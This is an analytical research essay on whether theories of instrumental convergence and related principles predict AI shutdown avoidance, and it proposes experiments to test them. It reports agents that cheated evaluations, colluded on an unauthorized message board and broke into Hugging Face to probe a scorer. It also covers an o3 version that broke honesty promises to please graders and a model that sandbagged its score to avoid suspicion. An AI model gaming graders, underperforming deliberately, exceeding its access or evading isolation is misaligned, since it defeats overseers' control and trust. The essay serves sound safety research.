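Bostrom argues that certain means are useful for many goals, but his thesis doesn't imply that every kind of training produces an agent with one of those goals. OLMo's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to tasks such as math and coding problems, which a model can't solve better by having money, extra copies of itself or continued operation. Alparslan and colleagues also make this point, and suggest that such training may narrow a model's behavior around the reasoning that earns rewards.

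The thesis implies a rising curve only if training gave OLMo a lasting goal, the goal carried over from math problems to stories about climate conferences, and the model's written plans reveal it. The curve fell instead, which is evidence against the combination of the thesis and these assumptions. A defender can keep the thesis by dropping any one of the assumptions, but then a rising curve wouldn't have supported the thesis either.

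He et al. made a reasonable attempt at a forecast, because they stated a direction that the data could have contradicted. In OLMo, the data did contradict it, though the evidence is limited to one judge and 76 prompts. This result is enough to reject "more reinforcement learning means more instrumental behavior" as a general rule, but not enough to predict what the next model will do.

### Imitation, misread instructions and score-seeking

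If the amount of training toward an objective doesn't predict these behaviors, another explanation might. Three are common, and each has different implications from instrumental convergence.

The imitation account starts with pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users are then interacting with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. On this account, an agent resists shutdown if the character would do so in that scene. Resistance should be most common in situations that resemble a familiar plot, even when it gains the agent nothing, and changing the stories in the training text should change the behavior. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding positive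 examples of AI characters to that text. A simple version of the imitation account doesn't easily explain the results of *Instrumental Choices*, where agents rarely took a permitted shortcut unless it was useful. A more careful version could explain them by assuming that competent characters don't bother with useless shortcuts either.

If agents misbehave because they misread their instructions or receive conflicting ones, telling them clearly which instruction takes priority should stop the misbehavior. It did when Google DeepMind told Gemini 2.5 Pro that shutdown came first. Agents should also waver in harmless conflicts where nothing is at stake for them. Confusion about instructions explains less well why some agents keep working after confirming that a request to stop is genuine.

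Score-seeking means acting to get a high grade from whatever evaluates the agent, whether or not the task is done as intended. Most researchers call it reward-seeking, and people often confuse it with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes the two. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. For example, a simulated boat that goes around in circles collecting points is hacking its reward, but it isn't seeking a score because it has no concept of one. A coding model is seeking a score without reward hacking if it notices it could cheat on its tests but does the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating.

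Score-seeking implies that an agent's behavior will change with its beliefs about the grader, even if its beliefs about what the user wants stay the same. But if we don't know what the agent believes about the grader, we can make score-seeking fit almost any result. It predicts that the arithmetic agent will edit the shutdown script if it thinks a grader is counting solved problems, and stop if it thinks a grader is checking for obedience. The free energy principle has the same problem with preferences. The remedy in both cases is to specify the beliefs or preferences before looking at the behavior.

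None of these explanations excludes instrumental reasoning. A character can scheme, an agent that misread its instructions can look for the best way to carry out what it thinks they say, and a score-seeker has a reason to acquire whatever would raise its score. The explanations differ mainly on where the goal comes from, which the power-seeking theorems don't specify.

### Which traits training makes more common

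Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model is meant to predict an AI system's motives from what training reinforces. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation within the AI that influences its actions (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern's influence is how much the actions would change without it. Patterns gain influence when they lead to behavior that causes training to strengthen them. This is close to Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever produced the action, but it adds that some of the strengthened patterns may involve thinking about reward.

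Suppose the arithmetic agent could reach the right sum from any of three motives: wanting to solve the problem, wanting a high score, or wanting to score well now so that its developers will deploy it. All three lead to the same answer, so training strengthens all three, but they could lead to very different behavior once nobody is grading. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses this point and acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. The model can rule out motives that would do badly in training, but choosing among the rest requires knowing how common each was at the start.

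An exact relation describes how selection changes a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each response a score s for how strongly it shows some trait, such as flattering the user. T is the average of s over the model's responses. After a training update, the probability of each response is ω times what it was before. The change in the trait is then

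ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω × Δs

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the update tends to favor responses that show the trait. Δs is the change in a given response's trait score, which is zero for traits that anyone can judge from the text alone. Biologists call this relation the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next.

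For example, suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and an update multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.2 and each wrong one by 0.8. If 60% of the correct responses and 20% of the wrong ones mention a grader, then 40% of all responses mention one before the update. Afterward the share is ½ × 1.2 × 60% + ½ × 0.8 × 20%, or 44%. It rose because correct responses mentioned a grader more often than wrong ones did, even though nobody rewarded the model for mentioning it. If correct and wrong responses had mentioned a grader equally often, the share would have stayed at 40%.

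Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, a trait that had no effect on reward rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt. They varied the hints' accuracy from 10% to 90% and rewarded only correct answers. To measure sycophancy, they checked whether changing a wrong hint moved the model's answers toward the new suggestion. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change.

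That match is weaker evidence of predictive power than it sounds, because the Price equation is true by definition and the researchers calculated ω by comparing the model's probabilities before and after each update. They showed that the relation can be estimated accurately from a limited number of responses. Forecasting a trait would require estimating the covariance beforehand, for instance by checking whether high-scoring responses show the trait more often than low-scoring ones.

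Even so, the relation describes how training could produce a tendency to avoid shutdown, which the power-seeking theorems do not. The tendency spreads if training strengthens the responses that show it, whether or not most goals favor staying on. Even when avoiding shutdown is not rewarded in training, the tendency can spread if it occurs alongside a trait that is, such as persistence.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework meant to identify and measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as score-seeking.

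Variety might have this effect because it reduces the number of updates that reinforce each narrow habit. Suppose 1,000 successful updates are spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets at most 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can get 1,000. With 100 environments, the narrow habit gets at most 10, and the general strategy can still get 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which score-seeking reasoning that is very rare at first can still become dominant if training is varied enough. When the reasoning's initial frequency and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is almost a straight line. Each tenfold drop in initial frequency therefore requires multiplying the variety by about the same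 factor for the reasoning to become dominant.

Other strategies, such as following instructions, checking one's work and keeping backups, also work in many environments. More varied environments should therefore favor score-seeking over instruction-following only where graders reward something other than what the instructions ask for. The strategies a model starts with also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, which suggests that imitation and score-seeking could work together. Pretraining would supply the possible characters and habits, and reinforcement learning would make the successful ones more common.

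### Later versions of o3 and their graders

Score-seeking is hard to observe because graders usually reward what developers want. A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score then behave identically. Researchers could put a conflict between the grader and the user into the prompt, but capable models may recognize it as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code in the style that users preferred.

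Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the models' beliefs instead. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of responses that use style f, the measure is

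Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't)

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The contrast matters because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume users wanted the same thing. In early trials, models did make inferences of this kind. One that researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

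To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. A version that had learned to hack its reward shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

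They then applied the method to checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, the results changed much less over training. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, one might expect those preferences to strengthen too.

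A further test gave the agent a choice between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Using the same log-odds measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A strong drive to finish tasks can't explain why the late version kept its promise 91% of the time in the last column, because the task was still there, the company's leadership supposedly wanted it done, and only the grader asked for honesty. Before it read the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so it may already have acted by default as if graders reward finishing the task.

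This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can increase score-seeking, but it comes from unreleased versions of one OpenAI model, mostly on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues say a model may think about graders on tasks like its training tasks but not in ordinary conversation. They also don't distinguish an agent that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining.

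Models' written reasoning also supports this. In tests designed to reveal whether models reason about a grader, the two o3 versions did so in 30–32% of transcripts. OpenAI found that reasoning about the situation, rather than the task, increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

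The o3 and OLMo results go in opposite directions, but they measure different things and the developers rewarded different tasks. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's behavior. When OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded beneficial traits to a broader mix, the model became more truthful and more open to correction. It also improved on dozens of tests of deception, reward hacking and other problems, including in areas the training hadn't covered. Knowing what the training rewarded would therefore help more in forecasting a model's behavior than knowing how much training there was.

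### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest account of why they did it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

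Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), within four hours agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation, and they then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheats. METR judged that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

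Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this from any of the principles or their rivals, so any comparison has to reconstruct what each would have implied:

| Explanation | What someone relying on it could have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Agents acquire access, information and allies that help with their goal | They did, but the thesis doesn't identify the goal |
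| Empowerment or path entropy | Agents collect access of any kind, whether or not it affects the task | Their effort was mainly about the scorer |
| Imitation | Agents in a hacking exercise behave like hackers, attacking impressive targets or looking for the answers | They did break into an outside company, but mostly not for the answers |
| Misread instructions | Agents treat outside systems as part of the exercise and try to complete it properly | They may have misjudged the limits, but they put days of work into cheating |
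| Score-seeking | Agents investigate the scorer and try to influence it | This is close to what METR found |

Score-seeking fits best because it is the only one of these explanations that would have predicted the agent's focus on the scorer. Misread instructions could explain why an agent thought it was allowed to attack an outside company, and even why it took some interest in scoring, since an honest test-taker also wants to know what counts as a solution. But an agent that wants to solve a task properly has much less reason to spend days getting a scorer to accept cheats.

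Instrumental convergence explains behavior better here than in the OLMo study. Access to another company's computers has no value in itself to a score-seeker, and the agents pursued it because it seemed useful for something else. Cooperation was useful in the same way. But a score-seeker needs only ordinary planning to recognize that access and cooperation are useful, so the theorem that most reward functions favor keeping options open adds nothing to the explanation. If the agents had gathered access or computing power that had no bearing on their scores, or had tried to keep it after the evaluation ended, that would have supported a more general tendency.

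The incident is also weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests. The 700 participants were far from 700 independent observations, because they shared a message board where a few persuasive posts could have given hundreds of them the same idea. The investigators also had to infer motives from what the agents did and wrote. Finally, score-seeking should be easiest to find in an evaluation, where agents are being scored. The same agents might have had no interest in Hugging Face if they had been doing a job that nobody was grading.

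## Tests that would confirm or refute each principle

Researchers could only fit their explanations of the Hugging Face break-in to events that had already happened. In an experiment, they can choose a situation where the explanations lead to different predictions and write those predictions down beforehand.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors explanation A over explanation B:

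LR = P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent takes shortcuts because they help or out of habit. They run it 20 times on a task where a permitted shortcut helps, and 20 times on a version where the shortcut makes no difference. These numbers are invented.

| Version of the job | Forecast of "because they help" | Forecast of "out of habit" | Runs with the shortcut | Likelihood ratio |
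|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut useful | 30% | 15% | 6 of 20 | 4.2 |
| Shortcut useless | 2% | 15% | 0 of 20 | 17.2 |

The ratio is (0.30/0.15)⁶ × (0.70/0.85)¹⁴, or 4.2, in the useful version and (0.98/0.85)²⁰, or 17.2, in the useless version. If the runs are independent, the ratios multiply to about 73, so someone who had thought habit ten times as likely as usefulness should now think usefulness about seven times as likely as habit.

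Most of the evidence comes from the set of 20 runs in which the agent took no shortcuts. A different rate wouldn't make the habit explanation fit better, because 15% is the single rate that best fits 6 uses in 40 runs. But the calculation compares only two explanations. An agent that imitates competent characters from its training text might also take shortcuts 30% and 2% of the time, and these data couldn't distinguish it from an agent that takes them because they help.

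### Empowerment: two routes to the same reward

Researchers could train small networks to walk to a flag in a maze. Two equally long corridors lead to flags worth the same reward, one in an open hall and the other in a closet. After touching a flag, the agent has ten more steps but can't earn any more reward. In two steps it can reach 13 cells in the hall, or 3.70 bits of empowerment, but only 3 cells in the closet, or 1.58 bits. Both corridors are open in the test, but during training only one is open at a time, each equally often, so that every agent learns both routes.

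This applies the condition that Salge and colleagues attach to their claim, "everything else being equal". If the empowerment hypothesis is right, most agents will choose the hall. If training teaches agents only to collect reward, about half should choose the hall when researchers vary which side it is on, though a single agent might favor one side by accident. A share near or below half would count against the hypothesis. Researchers would also have to train the agents without an entropy bonus, which can itself reward an agent for having options.

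A second group of agents could train in mazes where the flag sometimes moves after they arrive, so that being in the hall earns more reward. If only this group prefers the hall, then agents learn to keep their options open when doing so earns rewards, and the preference is not a general feature of trained agents.

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes experiments with a similar design, in which people, rats, pigeons and monkeys preferred a stage where they could choose between two actions to one where they had to take a particular action. It notes that the subjects may like control, but may also be curious or want to explore outcomes they could exploit later. Curiosity and exploration would not explain a preference in the maze if the agents already know both rooms.

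### Path entropy: more branches, same reward

The path entropy test varies how many branches lie ahead. Suppose one door leads to eight final rooms and the other to two, and the agent chooses which way to go at each fork. All the rooms are equally far away and give the same reward. An agent that treats all paths as equally likely, as in Mann and Garnett's model, will choose the eight-room door 80% of the time. That falls to 67% if the door leads to four rooms, and to 50% if it leads to two. An agent that only maximizes reward has no reason to favor either door, however many rooms each leads to. If the agent's choices don't shift toward the door with more rooms, that counts against the principle.

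The agent must already know that all the rooms give the same reward. If each room's reward were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of eight rooms would give 8/9 on average and the best of two would give 2/3, so an ordinary reward-seeking agent would also favor having more rooms.

In a variant, chance picks the room after the agent has chosen a door. The eight-room door still has 3 bits of path entropy, but what happens behind it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. A preference for that door would be evidence for path entropy over empowerment.

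Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested something close to this variant on 20 hungry people in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015). Each person chose between two lotteries that contained different numbers of snacks. For some choices, the surprise-minimization model predicted a preference for one lottery, while the expected-value model predicted the opposite preference or a nearly even split. In 75% of those cases, people chose the lottery that the surprise-minimization model predicted, usually the one with more kinds of snack. They also tended to prefer a larger set of colors when there was nothing to win.

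The researchers present this as evidence for free-energy minimization, because in their version an agent tries to match a distribution of preferred outcomes. But path entropy also predicts a preference for more possible outcomes, and a simple liking for variety would produce the same preference. The experiment is evidence against pure value maximization, but it doesn't show which alternative is right.

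### Free energy: fix the preferences first

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, suggest using active-inference models to identify the traits that make an AI system an agent. They write that if an active-inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model, and never its decision rule. That is true of an agent built to minimize expected free energy, but if researchers reasoned this way about any other system, they could explain away every failed prediction.

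To prevent this, researchers could estimate an agent's preferences from one set of choices and use them to predict another. They would first let a tool-using agent choose among files whose contents it knows, and record the probabilities it assigns to the outputs of various commands. They would then settle on estimates of its preferences and beliefs, and on one formula for expected free energy, G, before offering it new choices.

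In the earlier example, an agent can read its shutdown script or carry on without looking. With no preference among the possible observations, G was 0.41 nats for reading and 1.10 for carrying on. Active-inference models commonly make the probability of an action proportional to e^(−G), which gives a 67% chance of reading. A rival model with the same preferences but no value for information gives 50%. If the agent's first set of choices shows a strong preference for seeing nothing, the forecasts fall to 20% for the active-inference model and 11% for the rival. The free-energy account would fail this test if the rival predicted the new choices at least as well.

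The test needs to include something the agent doesn't know but can find out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with an infinite horizon and discounting, the expected-free-energy agent in their comparison behaves exactly like an agent that earns 1 point for every step it stays alive. A pure survival task of that kind therefore couldn't be used to tell the two agents apart.

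Schwartenbeck and colleagues estimated people's preferences from their choices, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the same people's ratings of the snacks. This was a useful step, but they compared their models on the same choices they had used to fit them. The proposed test would use new choices.

### A machine on which the principles disagree

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine that could test several principles at once. Its alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent presses "inspect" or one of two "play" buttons, and the choice is permanent. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. Playing keeps the display on, with a digit that the agent controls and a color that changes at random.

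They prove that an agent maximizing empowerment always plays, because it can keep changing the digit. An agent that seeks surprising observations also always plays. But an agent that minimizes expected free energy one step ahead favors inspecting if it has no preference among the displays and thinks the alarm equally likely to ring or never ring. Inspecting gains it 0.69 nats of information, while playing gains it none.

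A maximum-occupancy agent that counts only the variety of its own actions inspects a third of the time, because all three buttons keep working in both modes and it is indifferent among them. An agent with no preferences does the same, so this machine can't provide evidence for that version of the principle.

### Power-seeking: one, three or nine alternatives

Krakovna and Kramar derive that when an agent has n recurring alternatives to shutdown, at least n/(n + 1) of possible goals favor avoiding it. To test whether training produces such goals in at least that proportion, researchers could train many networks to navigate from a map, each with its own random rewards for different types of room. The test map would contain unfamiliar rooms, an off state, and one, three or nine rooms where the agent could stay. It would also have to meet the proof's other conditions.

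The agent should have only two buttons, "shut down" and "continue", with all the alternative rooms behind "continue". If each alternative had its own button, an agent that pressed buttons at random would avoid shutdown at exactly the theorem's minimum rate.

| Alternatives to shutdown | Predicted minimum | Random presses, one button per option | Random presses, two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
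| 3 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The off state must also look the same for every agent. If researchers shuffled its appearance along with that of the other rooms, only one in n + 1 of the agents that plan would prefer it. The shuffling alone would make the result match the theorem, whatever effect training had.

The rival here is the view that networks learn habits, not goals. On that view, the number of rooms behind the "continue" button shouldn't matter, and avoidance should stay near 50% if researchers swap the buttons' positions. To tell a true rate of 75% from 50%, the number of agents needed is approximately

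N = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.5)]² ≈ 29

The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rate is 50%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 75%. About 30 agents are enough. If 21 or more of them avoid shutdown, researchers can reject a rate of 50%. If 17 or fewer do, they can reject the predicted minimum of 75%. A result of 18 to 20 is compatible with both rates. Distinguishing a rate of 90% from 75% takes about 54 agents.

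The agents must be trained independently. Running one agent a thousand times measures one trained policy very precisely, but the count in Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns how goals vary. If avoidance fell below the minimum in agents that could read the map and plan, that would be evidence against the assumption that training draws goals evenly, but it wouldn't refute the theorem, which is about optimal policies.

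### Controls

Registering forecasts in advance prevents researchers from choosing the horizon, preferences or definition of power after seeing what the agent did. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) registered their research questions before testing 23 language models in 11 environments. They independently varied 12 features of each situation, such as a threat to the model or a conflict over goals, and collected 628,653 samples.

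They also describe a problem that registration alone doesn't remove. Suppose researchers keep revising a scenario with a threat until a model misbehaves, then delete the threat. Misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers picked a version that happened to produce an unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each revision on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

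The most direct control for habit is to compare useful and useless versions of an action, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did for shortcuts. Results so far are mixed. Usefulness clearly mattered in the shortcut study, but Järviniemi and colleagues found only small effects from whether misbehavior would achieve anything. They see this as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of a story than to consequences, but they warn that their descriptions of the consequences were subtle and that they didn't check whether the models believed them.

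Instructions should leave no doubt about what the user wants. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied a test in which a document said that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In two revisions that clarified that the researchers wanted a good score, this fell to 4–7%, close to the model's ordinary error rate. They conclude that confusion caused all of the deliberate failure. This conclusion may be too strong, because one revision told models to ignore the section on consequences and the other labeled that section as removed from their view.

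Checks for whether a model is aware of being tested are not fully reliable. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched 1,680 transcripts and found 11 clear cases, but a search can't find awareness that a model doesn't express. Automated judgments can also depend on the scoring scale. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), two scales agreed on 86–91% of responses from OLMo-3 models before post-training but only 37–47% afterward. A better approach may be to avoid revealing the test in the prompt, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing models' beliefs through fine-tuning. They suggest that this method could measure other tendencies. For example, researchers could teach one copy of a model that a certain file keeps it running and another copy that the file does nothing, then see which copy protects the file.

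Testing several training checkpoints guards against mistaking a temporary change for a trend. Alparslan and colleagues would have reported a rise if they had compared the first OLMo-3 checkpoint only with step 200, and a fall if they had compared it only with the final model. Researchers can also use earlier checkpoints to forecast whether shutdown avoidance will rise, based on how often it coincides with reward. But Soubki and colleagues note that a trait can't spread through its association with reward if none of the model's responses show it.

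Researchers also need to know that the agent was capable of the behavior they are testing for. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan and colleagues separate what agents do on their own from what they can do with guidance. An agent that leaves its shutdown script alone because it can't find the file provides no evidence about its preferences.

### Looking inside the network

Agents can behave the same way for different reasons, so it would help to know what information the network uses. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In the maze test, a probe might find that the network encodes the size of each room. This would show only that the information is there, so researchers could then alter that signal. If this changed the agent's choice between equally rewarded flags, it would be evidence that the agent uses room size to decide.

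Højmark and colleagues review similar work on awareness of graders. Anthropic found signs of such awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

Internal evidence could also test the premise that agents plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studied networks trained to search for food in a simulated world. The networks learned to remember food patches and plan ahead without a built-in planner, but the researchers could detect this only with analysis tools inspired by neuroscience. An experiment that measured only reward might therefore miss planning.

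### What researchers can test now

The maze, door and shutdown-button experiments need only small networks, and researchers could run them today. The power-seeking test would take about 90 training runs with 30 agents in each condition, or somewhat more to distinguish 90% from 75%. Language-model agents are already capable enough for the free-energy test and for a test in which they choose between equally useful commands that leave them with different permissions.

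The power-seeking test is harder to apply to language models. Researchers could fine-tune 30 copies of a small language model with different rewards, but the copies might all have inherited the same response to shutdown from their shared pretraining. They would then provide less evidence than 30 separately pretrained models.

Järviniemi and colleagues say that turning theories such as instrumental convergence into testable forecasts is a "grand challenge" for the field, and that their own study doesn't provide direct evidence on the deeper questions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Before running any of these tests, a defender and a critic of a principle could agree on which result would change their minds.

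Other claims concern agents more capable than today's. These include Turner and colleagues' conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and the forecast that AI systems will seize power when they can get nearly all of it. Small simulations can check the logic of these claims, but not whether a real agent would notice a chance to take resources or power and act on it. A more capable agent may also be better at recognizing when a test has staged such a chance, so its good behavior in the test would be weaker evidence of how it would act when the chance is real.
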